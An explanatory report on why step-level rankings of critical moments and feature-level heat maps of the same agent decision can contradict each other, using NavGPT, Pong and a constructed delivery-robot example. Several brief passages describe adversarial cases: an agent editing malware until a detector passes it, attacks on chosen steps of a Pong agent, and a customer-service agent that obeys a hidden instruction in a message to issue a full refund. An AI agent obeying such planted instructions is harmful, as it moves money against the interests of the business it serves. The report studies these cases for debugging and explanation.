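# Why step-level and feature-level explanations of the same agent decision can contradict each other

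## Explaining a decision by its moment and by its evidence

In machine learning, an agent is a program that acts repeatedly in an environment, where each action affects what the program encounters next. Researchers often explain an agent's success or failure by timing or by input. A step-level explanation ranks the moments in an episode (one run from start to finish) by how much each affected the result. A feature-level explanation ranks the parts of the input, such as pixels, objects, words or sensor values, by how much each influenced a decision. The two explanations can contradict each other about the same event. A failure by a navigation agent called NavGPT is a simple example.

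*NavGPT* (Zhou, Hong and Wu, 2023) presents an agent that follows written directions through simulated buildings. GPT-4 makes the choices but never receives an image. At each stopping point, the system takes 24 views (eight headings at three elevations). A captioning model describes them in words, and an object detector adds the objects within three metres. GPT-4 reads these descriptions, the directions and a summary of the journey so far, then writes out some reasoning and names the next viewpoint. *DEFT* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to explain such agents, shows a run in which NavGPT should have gone upstairs. At step 5 it detected the staircase correctly but got the direction wrong, went down and never recovered.

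"Step 5" and "the staircase" both explain that failure. An engineer who has only the step number still has to work out what in the scene misled the agent. One who has only the staircase may not know at which step it misled the agent. It would be natural to compute both explanations, but they come from separate calculations, and nothing guarantees that they will agree.

*AIRS* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a paper on agents for computer security, uses the terms "step-level" and "feature-level". Its example is an agent that edits malware step by step until a detector lets it through. A feature-level explanation identifies the part of the program's call graph (the map of which functions call which) that led to one edit, while a step-level explanation identifies the edits that got the malware past the detector. Yu and colleagues argued that feature-level explanations give little insight into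 why the agent ultimately succeeds or fails.

### Policy, return and value

Four terms from reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward, recur throughout. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. The return is the total reward the agent collects over an episode, with later rewards sometimes discounted. The state value is the return the agent can expect from a given situation if it follows its policy. The action value is the return it can expect if it first takes a particular action in that situation and then follows its policy. At the foot of NavGPT's staircase, if the agent is rewarded for getting closer to the goal, "up" has a high action value and "down" has a low one.

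In symbols, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ chooses action $a$ in state $s$. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) writes the return from time $t$ as

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1},$$

where $R$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the discount. The two values are then expectations of that return:

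$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s;\, \pi], \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s, a;\, \pi].$$

The conditions are listed to the right of each bar: the state at time $t$, the action taken there (for $Q$ only), and the policy the agent otherwise follows. The state value $V$ is the average of the action values $Q$, weighted by how often the policy takes each action.

These definitions separate two things one might want to explain, the action a policy produces and the return a run of actions produces. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by what they explain, which it calls their target, and separates sequences of interactions from single choices of action.

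### Finding the critical steps

A critical step is one at which acting differently would change the return a great deal. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, give the example of a self-driving car on a highway. With no other vehicles nearby, it hardly matters whether the car speeds up a little or drifts slightly to one side. When the vehicle in front slams on its brakes, the car must slow down at once. Huang and colleagues turn this into a number, the value gap, by comparing the best action with the average one:

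$$\text{gap}(s) = Q^{\pi}(s, a^{*}) - \bar{Q}(s),$$

where $a^{*}$ is the action with the highest value in state $s$ and $\bar{Q}(s)$ is the plain average of the values of all the available actions. A state counts as critical if its gap exceeds some threshold. The average on the right is what the agent could expect if it chose at random for one step and then went back to its policy, so the gap is the expected price of a single random move.

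Comparing the best action with the average matters because the result depends on how many of the actions are good. Suppose a state offers ten actions, nine with a value of 1 and one with a value of 0. The gap between the best action and the average is 0.1. If only one action has a value of 1 and the other nine have a value of 0, the gap is 0.9. The older measure, best action minus worst, gives 1 in both cases, although a careless agent would usually choose well in the first and badly in the second. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) starts from best minus worst and, after trying several adjustments, adjusts it using the state's own value as a stand-in for closeness to the goal.

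Value gaps take little computation when a trained agent comes with action values. GPT-4 doesn't come with them, so for NavGPT they would have to be estimated with another model. Yu and colleagues also object that values describe an average over many possible futures, whereas the person asking usually wants to know about one run. Huang and colleagues also tried a version that needs only the policy, which called a state critical when the policy strongly preferred a few actions, but they found it less reliable.

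Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, do without action values altogether. They freeze the agent they want to explain and train a second network, the mask network, to interfere with it. At every step both receive the current state. The agent proposes an action, and the mask network outputs a 0 or a 1. On a 0 the agent's action goes ahead. On a 1 the system throws it away and plays a different action, drawn at random. The episode then continues from wherever that leads. Training pushes the mask network to interfere as often as it can while keeping the return where it was, that is, to minimise

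$$|\eta(\pi) - \eta(\bar\pi)|,$$

where $\eta$ is the expected total reward, $\bar\pi$ is the original agent and $\pi$ is the agent with some of its actions randomised. A network that never interfered would score a perfect zero, so Cheng and colleagues also require a minimum rate of interference. After training, the steps that the network leaves alone are the critical ones, and the probability of a 1 gives a ranking: the higher it is, the less the step matters.

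Their example is the video game Pong, in which two paddles knock a ball back and forth. After the agent hits the ball towards its opponent, it has a few steps in which it can move its paddle anywhere without affecting the game. When the ball is about to reach its own paddle, a random move will probably lose the point. Accordingly, the trained mask network ranks the frames with the ball approaching the agent as most important and those with the ball moving away as least important.

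Over ten games, the masked agent's return differed from the original's by about 5 per cent on average and 15 per cent at worst. Cheng and colleagues then measured fidelity, which is how well an explanation matches what the agent does when someone changes the supposedly important part. They forced random actions at the steps each method ranked highest and recorded how far the reward moved. StateMask had the highest fidelity in every game, as might be expected, since its training also randomises actions. In a more practical test, attacks on a tenth of the steps cut the Pong agent's winning rate by about 85 percentage points when the steps were chosen with StateMask, and by 36 when they were chosen by a form of the value gap. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that if a helpful step and a harmful one in the same run cancel out, the return doesn't change and the mask network may miss both.

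Two methods that preceded StateMask ranked time steps without intervening in the episodes. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) fitted a statistical model to recorded episodes to predict the final reward, and used the model's weights to measure the importance of each time step. AIRS did the same with neural networks that compute new weights for every episode, so the ranking is specific to that episode.

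Work since 2025 has mostly moved towards more complicated agents. Maliha and Hougen (2025), in *MAGIC-MASK*, extend StateMask to groups of agents, which share the states they have already masked so that their peers can explore others. For language-model agents, whose steps may be web searches or payment-system calls, several groups rerun the episode instead of training a mask. *CARL* (2025) resamples a search agent's actions at 294 states from 70 question-answering tasks and records how much the reward varies. The reward barely changes at more than half of the states, while its standard deviation exceeds 0.4 at around a tenth. If that is typical, a good ranking of steps greatly reduces how much of an episode someone has to read.

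*CausalFlow* (2026) takes a failed run, replaces one step with an alternative, reruns the rest and looks for replacements that turn failure into success. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) defines the critical error step as the earliest one at which a correct action would have saved the run. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) lets the same agent decide again from the same state, rather than inserting a random or correct action. It runs the episode forward many times and measures how the probability of a bad outcome shifts, with a confidence interval.

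Shah's running example is a customer-service agent that reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent finds the order, decides on a refund, sends the money and closes with a polite note. The payment step only carries out the decision made in the step before it. Rerunning the agent from an early, harmless step also redraws everything after it, including the bad decision, so the harmless step appears to matter. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which deciding again still makes a measurable difference. So far, the method has been validated only on small artificial cases where the step at fault is known, and it finds that step.

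These definitions could give different results for NavGPT's staircase. If GPT-4 misread the stairs every time, resampling step 5 would always produce the same wrong turn, and Shah's measure would show no effect. Substituting the correct action would still have led to a successful journey, so *TRAJDEBUG* could select step 5. Step-level methods can therefore disagree with each other, even before they are compared with a feature-level explanation such as a heat map.

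### Finding the influential inputs

Feature-level methods hold the moment fixed and vary what the agent observes. Each assigns every part of the input an attribution, a number that says how much that part contributed to a chosen output. With images, the usual display is a heat map, which shows the attribution of each region by colour. (Many papers call it a saliency map.)

The most direct way to get one is to damage a region and see what changes. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur a small patch of the screen around one point, feed the altered frame to the agent, and compare the scores it gives to the possible actions before and after. For a patch centred on pixel $(i,j)$ at time $t$, the attribution is

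$$S_{\pi}(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2,$$

where $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far, $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with the patch blurred in the last frame, and $\pi_u$ stands for the raw action scores before the network converts them into probabilities. Repeating this across the screen gives the map. They prefer a blur to a grey square because a square adds edges and colours that were never in the scene. A blur over the ball in Pong only makes the ball's position less certain.

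The same procedure works on the agent's estimate of the state value if $V^{\pi}$ replaces the action scores. Greydanus and colleagues drew both maps for their agents, using the same frame and blur for each, and found that the regions important to the action were generally very different from those important to the value.

Their Pong agent also behaved unexpectedly. As the ball approached, the heat map for the action highlighted the agent's own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. After the agent had hit a winning shot, the heat centred on the ball, though neither paddle could then alter the outcome. Greydanus and colleagues attribute the lack of heat on the approaching ball to the game's predictability, since the ball and opponent move in a fixed way and the agent had learned a precise routine that needed little checking against the screen.

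*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2024) points out that blurring one patch at a time can overlook regions that matter only in combination. It instead trains a network, VisionMask, to produce a whole map at once for each available action. The pixels kept by the chosen action's map should lead the agent to choose that action over the others. The remaining pixels, which the method replaces with plain background, should carry no useful information about what to do.

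Another family of methods uses gradients, which measure how fast an output changes as one nudges an input. A plain gradient can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat from then on. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, which suggests that the input had no influence, although without it the output would have been 0. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline such as a black image, moves in a straight line to the real input, and adds up the gradients on the way:

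$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

Here $F$ is the output to explain, $x$ the input, $x'$ the baseline, $i$ the feature, and $\alpha$ the fraction of the path from $x'$ to $x$ covered so far. In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the integral is one half. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

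Nobody outside OpenAI can compute gradients through GPT-4, and in NavGPT, GPT-4 reads captions rather than images. To draw a pixel heat map for NavGPT, Wang and colleagues therefore train surrogates, simpler models that imitate the agent's choices from the images, and apply integrated gradients to those. The map directly shows which pixels influenced the surrogates' choices, and how much it reveals about NavGPT depends on how well the surrogates imitate it.

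Shapley values come from the theory of how to share a cost or a gain among people who produced it together. The features are the players. They join one at a time, each switching from its baseline value to its actual value, and each receives credit for the change in output at the moment it joins. Since the credit depends on who joined earlier, the method averages over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{O}\big[v(B_O(i) \cup \{i\}) - v(B_O(i))\big].$$

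Here $n$ is the number of features, $O$ runs over all $n!$ orderings, and $B_O(i)$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in ordering $O$. $v(S)$ is the output when the features in $S$ have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values.

Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a two-player example in which Shapley values and integrated gradients assign credit differently. The output is the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$. Both are 0 in the baseline, and the actual input is $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$. If $x_1$ changes to its actual value first, the output stays at 0 because $x_2$ is still 0. The output rises to 1 only when $x_2$ changes, so $x_2$ gets all the credit. In the opposite order, $x_1$ gets all the credit. Shapley values average the two orders and give each input one half. Integrated gradients instead follow the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Along that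 line $x_1$ is always the smaller number, so only changes in $x_1$ affect the output, and $x_1$ gets 1 while $x_2$ gets 0. Sundararajan and colleagues regard the choice between these answers as somewhat subjective, but they object to the amount of computation Shapley values require for images. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features and an astronomical number of orderings, whereas integrated gradients need between 20 and 300 calls to the network.

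The players in the formula don't have to be features. Shah also applies it to steps, for failures that occur only if two steps both go wrong. In an artificial three-step example, the two steps that caused the failure received 0.44 and 0.45, and the third received about 0.

### What each method changes and measures

The table compares the methods. The third column gives the replacement, which is what each method substitutes for the original action or input.

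| Method | What it changes | What it puts in its place | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value gap, Huang and colleagues | The action at one step | The average over all actions | Expected return lost |
| StateMask, Cheng and colleagues | Actions at many steps of an episode | Random other actions | Change in expected total reward |
| EDGE, Guo and colleagues; AIRS, Yu and colleagues | Nothing; fits a model to recorded episodes | Nothing | Weight of each step in predicting the final reward |
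| *CARL* | The action at one state | Fresh draws of the action | Spread of the reward |
| *CausalFlow* | One step of a failed run | An alternative step | Whether failure becomes success |
| *TRAJDEBUG* | One step of a failed run | The correct action | Whether failure becomes success; earliest such step |
| Causal Agent Replay, Shah | One step, and all that follows | The same agent's new decisions | Shift in the probability of a bad outcome |
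| Blur heat map, Greydanus and colleagues | One patch of the image | A blurred copy of the patch | Change in action scores, or in state value |
| VisionMask, Zuo and colleagues | All pixels outside a learned mask | Plain background | Whether the agent still prefers the same action |
| Integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues | All features together, by degrees | A neutral baseline, such as a black image | Gradient of a chosen output, summed along the path |
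| Shapley values over features | Features one at a time, in every order | Baseline values | Average change in a chosen output |

The last column concerns rewards and outcomes in the rows down to Causal Agent Replay. In the rows below, it concerns an output of the agent at a single moment, usually its preference among actions. Much of the disagreement between the two levels comes from that difference and the one in the third column.

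### What counts as a contradiction

A ranking of steps and a heat map of one frame can look different without contradicting each other. Here, "contradiction" covers two situations. In the first, the methods point to different steps. If someone adds up the attributions within each step of NavGPT's journey and step 2 has the largest total, while StateMask singles out step 5, a reader who wants to know where to look has two incompatible answers. In the second, both methods pick the same step, but the evidence highlighted there is unrelated to why the step is critical. This would happen if the heat map highlighted a lamp at step 5, when the step matters because of the stairs.

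Results from Pong come close to a real example of this contradiction. StateMask marks the frames in which the ball nears the agent's paddle as critical, and the obvious reason is the ball. But the heat map that Greydanus and colleagues drew for such a moment highlights the paddle and barely highlights the ball. It highlights the ball strongly after the agent has hit it, when StateMask ranks the frames as least important. The two groups trained different agents, so nobody has shown that both results hold for the same one. The evidence is more direct for navigation agents. Wang and colleagues showed participants critical steps from one method and heat maps from another, and participants reported that the step was often right while the heat map beside it was noisy or contradictory.

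A heat map that highlighted the staircase at step 5 would count as agreement under this definition. But it would not show the mistake, because it could highlight the staircase whether NavGPT thought the stairs led up or down.

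## How the two explanations come to disagree

A constructed example helps separate the causes of disagreement. A delivery robot earns 1 if it arrives and 0 otherwise. It passes a fork, a bridge and a door, and chooses between two actions at each. At the fork, a sign points left or right equally often. The robot follows the sign, but both roads are equally good. On the bridge, the robot drives straight whatever its camera shows, and turning would put it in the river. At the door, a light is red or green equally often. The robot waits on red and goes on green, and the wrong choice ends the delivery.

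The fork is adapted from an example in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023). In that example, an agent reaches a junction where both turns lie on a shortest route, and it goes left if it sees a road sign and right otherwise.

Each place gets two scores. The feature score is the fall in the probability of the chosen action when someone hides the cue, which is the sign at the fork, the railings on the bridge and the light at the door. The robot still knows which place it has reached, and without the cue it acts as it does there on average. The step score is the fall in the return when the robot takes the other action and then carries on as usual. In symbols,

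$$\text{feature}(s) = \pi(a \mid s) - \pi_{\text{hidden}}(a \mid s), \qquad \text{step}(s) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - Q^{\pi}(s,a'),$$

where $a$ is the action the robot chose, $a'$ is the other one, and $\pi_{\text{hidden}}$ is its behaviour without the cue. At the fork and the door, hiding the cue turns a certain choice into a coin toss, so the probability falls from 1 to 0.5. On the bridge the robot drives straight with or without a view of the railings.

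| Place | Feature score: fall in the probability of the chosen action | Step score: fall in the return |
|---|---|---|
| Fork | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bridge | 0 | 1 |
| Door | 0.5 | 1 |

The columns have different units, so only the order within each one matters. The fork has strong evidence and no importance, and the bridge has the reverse. The two scores agree only at the door. An engineer who looked for problems where the heat maps were strongest would spend half the time on the fork and never examine the bridge.

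### Different targets

At the fork, the feature score explains the robot's action, while the step score explains its return. The sign determines the action, but the action doesn't affect the return. Beechey and colleagues make a similar point about their junction. They say the sign deserves a large share of the credit for the turn, but that it would be a mistake to conclude that the sign helps the agent perform well.

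An input can also affect the return without affecting the action. *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2022) discusses a policy that decides how much water to give a crop. Pests reduce the yield but don't affect how much water the policy chooses. They lower the action value of every amount of water equally, so the best amount stays the same.

Wang, Meng and colleagues built two measures that slightly change one feature of the situation. One records the resulting change in the action, and the other records the change in the action value. In the card game Blackjack, the player's own hand scored zero on the action measure at most steps, because adding or removing one point rarely changed the choice between drawing a card and stopping. The value measure did detect the hand's influence. The researchers recommend the action measure by default, although they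 thought the value measure gave the more reasonable explanation for Blackjack. So two feature-level explanations can conflict because one explains the action and the other explains its value, even before anyone compares either with a ranking of steps.

A heat map's target isn't always obvious. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) points out that when an agent is trained to estimate action values, each output combines how good the situation is with how good the action is in that situation. Suppose the delivery robot works this way and has a battery gauge that shows too little charge to arrive by either road. Covering the gauge would change the values of "left" and "right" by the same amount. A heat map for the output "left" would then highlight the gauge, even though the gauge doesn't affect the choice between left and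 right.

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) describes several kinds of heat map used in reinforcement learning. One takes gradients of the raw action scores, another measures the change in the policy after a blur, and another measures the change in action values after an object is masked. The survey also found 11 papers that used heat maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about agents' behaviour. Readers need to know which quantity a heat map explains before they can compare it with a list of critical steps.

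### Different replacements

Giving both scores the same target removes the disagreement in the fork example but not in the bridge example. If both measure the return, the feature score on the bridge is still 0, because the robot drives straight on and loses no return when someone hides the railings. The step score is still 1, because the robot loses its entire return when someone forces it to turn.

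The two scores now differ in what they substitute. The step score substitutes an action that the robot would never choose on the bridge, while the feature score substitutes a poorer view and lets the robot choose its action. Both results are useful because the feature score shows that no cue on the bridge keeps the robot on course, and the step score shows that leaving the course would be disastrous.

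Real explainers often differ in both target and replacement. In their study of NavGPT, Wang and colleagues score a step by sending the agent to a random alternative viewpoint and measuring the lost reward. They score pixels by starting from an all-black or all-white image and measuring the probability of a surrogate's action. They use the term "alignment gap" for the mismatch between the evidence that explains an action and the cues that make its step critical, and they attribute it to analysing the two in isolation. The robot example suggests, more specifically, that the differences in target and replacement would make these two procedures disagree about the fork and the bridge even if every calculation were perfect.

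The choice of step-level replacement matters less here. Huang and colleagues' value gap, which compares the best action with the average, would give the bridge and the door 0.5 instead of 1 and leave the fork at 0, without changing their order. The choice of what replaces an input can matter a great deal. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) examined 26 explanation methods and found that three choices define each one: how it removes features, which model behaviour it explains, and how it summarises each feature's influence. To remove a feature, some methods insert zeros or a neutral value, some average over plausible values, and some train a separate model for each set of features.

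Suppose an explainer covers the light at the door with a black rectangle, and the robot treats anything that isn't red as green. Covering a red light changes the probability of waiting from 1 to 0. Covering a green light changes nothing, because the robot goes anyway. The heat map for the door would be at full strength on red days and blank on green days, although the light decides the action on both. Integrated gradients would have the same problem. On a green day, the probability of going is 1 for both the real image and the black baseline, so the attributions add up to 1 − 1 = 0.

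Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the output is close to zero at the baseline. A policy can't meet that condition for every action, because the action probabilities must add up to 1 even for a black image. They also note that an altered image may look unnatural, so the output may fall only because nothing like it was in the training data. Covert and colleagues recommend averaging over the values a hidden feature could plausibly have given the visible ones, which they argue is the only approach consistent with the standard axioms of probability. The robot's feature scores follow this rule, so hiding the light gives a coin toss on both red and green days.

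Choosing a replacement also means choosing how many features to hide at once. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* has a version of the junction example in which the sign shows both a direction and a distance. If the agent can work out the turn from either, hiding only one has no effect, so an explainer that removed one feature at a time would find no evidence for the turn. Shapley values also include the case where both are hidden, and they give each feature 0.25. If the agent can use only the direction, the direction gets 0.5 and the distance gets 0.

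### Gradients that vanish when the policy is certain

A plain gradient makes no replacement, and for a policy that is nearly certain it is usually close to zero. With two actions, a network typically computes the probability $p$ of one of them from the difference $z$ between their raw scores, using $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The gradient with respect to a pixel $x$ is then

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}.$$

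The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the policy is undecided, about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99, and about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.999. If the robot sees a green light and goes with probability 0.999, the gradient for the light's pixels is about 250 times weaker than for an undecided robot with the same $\partial z/\partial x$. The heat map would be nearly blank, even though hiding the light would halve the probability of going.

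This problem is more serious when training links an agent's certainty to the importance of the step, as some methods do. Huang and colleagues trained their agents to collect reward while acting as randomly as possible. Such an agent learns to act randomly where its choice has little effect on the return and purposefully where the effect is large. Plain gradients of its action probabilities would therefore tend to be weakest at the critical steps, where an engineer most wants a heat map.

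One definition of a critical step makes the two explanations disagree by design. Huang and colleagues tried a policy-only rule that marks a state as critical when the policy's entropy (the spread of its probability over the actions) is low. The certainty that makes a step critical under this rule also shrinks the factor $p(1-p)$ in its heat map. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) raises another problem with the rule, which marks every state as critical if the policy is deterministic. The delivery robot is certain of its action at all three places, so the rule would list the fork along with the bridge and the door.

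Small but finite nudges can fail in a similar way. In one of Wang, Meng and colleagues' test cases, a car has to reach an endpoint as quickly as possible and stop there. The best policy is to accelerate fully up to a certain point and then brake fully. The measured importance of the car's distance from the end peaked between time steps 303 and 322, when the car was switching from accelerating to braking. Far from the switch, a small change in distance doesn't change the action. A ranking of steps could look quite different, since easing off the accelerator early would also make the trip take longer. Wang, Meng and colleagues add that a score of zero could mean either that the feature has no causal connection to the action or that the nudge was too small.

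*Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) calls this flattening of the output around the input "saturation". Integrated gradients are meant to avoid it. If a black image leaves the robot at the door undecided, the attributions add up to 0.999 − 0.5 = 0.499, very close to the feature score in the table. On the bridge they add up to zero, because the robot drives straight whether it is given the black image or the actual one. On a screen, this correct zero would look identical to the misleading near-zero that the plain gradient gives at the door.

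### Cues that the agent remembers

If the robot instead sees the light two steps before the door and remembers the colour, the picture at the door contains no cue. The step score at the door is still 1, because the wrong choice still ends the delivery. But the feature score is 0 for everything in the picture, because the robot would act the same way without any of it.

The heat map for the earlier step doesn't show the light's importance either. The robot drives past the light whatever its colour, so hiding the light has no effect on the action at that step. The light therefore gets no heat in any frame, even though it determines whether the delivery succeeds. To detect its effect, someone would have to hide the light in the earlier frame and check the action two steps later, when the probability of the chosen action would fall by 0.5.

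Many heat maps leave this comparison out. The blur method of Greydanus and colleagues alters only the latest frame. The researchers acknowledge that their agents' memory matters, but they mostly studied how the current state affects the current policy and ran only preliminary experiments on memory. This may help explain why their Pong agent's heat map barely highlighted the approaching ball. An agent that had already worked out the ball's path from earlier frames would rely less on the ball in the latest one. Blurring the ball in the earlier frames too could test this.

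The surrogates that Wang and colleagues trained for NavGPT also have a memory. At each step, they combine the directions and the current view with a state carried over from the previous step. The heat map assigns credit only to pixels in the current view. If seeing the staircase at step 4 had influenced the choice at step 5, the heat map for step 5 would not show that influence.

Wang, Meng and colleagues trace influence across time. They learn a model of how the variables at one step affect each other and the variables at the next, chain together a copy of the model for each step, and follow the effect of an early change through to a later action. In Blackjack, past actions had more influence on the final choice the closer they were to it, while the influence of the player's hand and the dealer's card stayed roughly constant. The method can be used only when it is known in advance which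 variables can affect which, and Wang, Meng and colleagues expect it to work poorly with images, so it isn't yet practical for an agent that navigates by pictures.

### Apparent and real conflicts

Some of these conflicts are only apparent: both explanations are right, but about different things. The fork is an example, since the sign does decide the turn and the turn doesn't affect the delivery. So is the bridge. The remembered light is another, provided that people read the blank heat map as "nothing in this picture mattered" and not as "nothing the robot saw mattered". (If the software stretches its colours to fill the scale, the map may not even look blank, and a doorknob could end up bright red.)

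In a real conflict, at least one explanation is wrong about what it is supposed to measure. If an engineer wants to know whether the light influenced the robot's choice, a plain gradient near zero gives the wrong answer, and so does the black rectangle when the light is green. Real conflicts can also come from a surrogate that imitates the agent badly, an agent that behaves differently on every run, or a method whose feature scores should add up to the step's score but don't.

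An apparent conflict calls for a clearer question, but a real one calls for a better calculation. One way to tell whether a conflict is real is to fix the target and the replacement, compute both scores again, and see whether the conflict remains. The target and the replacement correspond to two of the three choices that Covert and colleagues identified, which this report extends from features to steps.

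For the robot, let the target be the return and let the replacement be the robot's own behaviour with the cue hidden. On the feature side, someone hides the cue, lets the robot act, and records the lost return. On the step side, the cue stays visible, but someone replaces the robot's action with one drawn from $\pi_{\text{hidden}}$. Both procedures now measure

$$\sum_{a} \big[\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_{\text{hidden}}(a \mid s)\big]\, Q^{\pi}(s,a).$$

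At the fork the probabilities change but both actions are worth 1, so the gains and losses cancel and the sum is 0. On the bridge the probabilities don't change, so the sum is again 0. At the door the correct action is worth 1 and loses 0.5 in probability to an action worth 0, so the sum is 0.5. The two sides agree at all three places, so the original conflicts at the fork and the bridge were only apparent.

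Suppose instead that an engineer fixes the target and replacement in this way, and the heat map for the door is still blank while the step calculation gives 0.5. Then one of them is wrong, and a direct trial can show which. If the engineer covers the light so that the robot has to guess, and about fifty out of a hundred deliveries fail, the heat map is wrong.

The test only checks calculations, and the matched scores are not a substitute for the original ones. The bridge now scores 0 in both explanations, although anyone deciding where to install a guard rail would want to know about it. Changing the input until the robot turns can't match the scores on the bridge either, because the robot drives straight there whatever it sees. For the remembered light, the replacement has to cover every frame in which the light appears, or both explanations will give the light a score of 0 and miss its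 effect.

For NavGPT, the test would mean deleting the staircase from the descriptions at step 5, letting GPT-4 choose again many times, and finishing each journey. The replacement actions for the step-level score would have to come from those same choices instead of from viewpoints picked at random. This would require many calls to GPT-4, and Wang and colleagues did not try it. The explanations that their participants found contradictory combined a value gap, which concerns the return, with a heat map of the regions that supported the model's choice of action. Wang and colleagues attribute the contradictions to the agent's unstable behaviour, which would make them real. But because the value gap and the heat map explain different things, some of the contradictions may have been only apparent, like the conflict at the fork.

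## The view that they answer different questions

On one view, most disagreements between step-level and feature-level explanations arise because the two explain different things, and these disagreements are useful. At the fork, the heat map explained the agent's turn, while the ranking of steps explained the delivery. By comparing the two, an engineer can see that the sign controls which way the agent turns but that the turn doesn't affect the delivery. Neither score alone would show this.

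The view rests on an idea from the philosophy of explanation, that people ask why one thing happened rather than another. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026), a paper on explaining recurring patterns in agents' behaviour, gives the example of a barn that burned down. The oxygen in the barn doesn't explain why it burned when the neighbouring buildings didn't, because they had oxygen too. A lit cigarette thrown into the hay does explain it. If the comparison were with a barn full of nitrogen, oxygen would be the right answer.

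The two levels likewise make different comparisons. The question "Why did NavGPT go down rather than up?" is about evidence, and the answer may be the staircase. "Why did the journey fail at step 5 rather than step 2?" compares two moments, and the answer depends on facts that no heat map of step 5 shows, such as how hard it is to recover after reaching the wrong floor. Rachum and colleagues pooled three surveys of explainable reinforcement learning and listed these as separate things to explain. They counted 105 papers on why an agent took an action and only 11 on questions about a whole episode, such as which of its time steps were critical.

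*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives a more practical example, in which an airline's language-model customer-service agent cancels a reservation. If an auditor asks which policy governed the cancellation, the correct source is a rule about the number of passengers. If the auditor asks where the agent got the reservation number, the correct source is the customer's request. Both questions concern the same action, but their answers lie at different points in the conversation. Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,396 such questions, each with its own correct source. Two reviewers who checked the sources agreed on 97.2 per cent of the cases they both examined, so the answer seems fairly definite once the question is fixed. However, the reviewers were checking answers that software had proposed, which makes agreement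 easier.

The neighbouring field of data attribution, which measures how much one training example shaped a model, has reached a similar conclusion. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, considers a learner that chooses an option, receives a reward, updates its policy and chooses again. To measure the first reward's influence, a researcher can weaken its effect on the learner, then either keep the second round exactly as it happened or let the altered learner choose again. Rege gives an example in which the two results have opposite signs and neither is a mistake. Rege argues that disagreements in this field usually concern which hypothetical change a method studies, and rarely the quality of the estimates. The parallel is close, since a heat map of one action also leaves out the action's consequences, while many step-level methods include them.

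Any two methods differ in some respect, so someone can always explain away a disagreement by saying that the methods answer different questions. The view is not worth much unless its proponents state those questions precisely enough that a disagreement could count against it.

### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning) defines these questions mathematically. Beechey and colleagues introduced it in 2023 and extended it in 2025 in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*. SVERL separates three things to explain: behaviour, the probability that the agent takes an action; outcome, the return the agent gets; and prediction, an estimate of that return by the agent or an observer.

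All three are feature-level explanations, and all three divide the credit with the Shapley formula. They differ in the characteristic function, which gives the value of the target when only some of the features are visible. Let $C$ be the set of visible features and $s_C$ their values in state $s$. For behaviour, the characteristic function is

$$\tilde\pi_s^a(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(a \mid S) \,\big|\, S_C = s_C\big],$$

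where the average runs over the states $S$ that the agent visits, weighted by how often it visits them. An agent that sees only $C$ thus acts as it does on average in all the situations that look the same to it. For outcome, the function is

$$\tilde v_s(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[G_t \,\big|\, s;\, \mu_C\big],$$

where $\mu_C$ is a policy that acts on partial information, according to $\tilde\pi_s^a(C)$, whenever the agent is in state $s$, and follows the original policy everywhere else. For prediction, it is

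$$\hat v_s(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat v(S) \,\big|\, S_C = s_C\big],$$

where $\hat v$ is the estimate of the return. The last two are easy to confuse. The outcome function hides features from the agent, which may then act differently and earn less. The prediction function hides them only from the person making the estimate, while the agent still sees everything.

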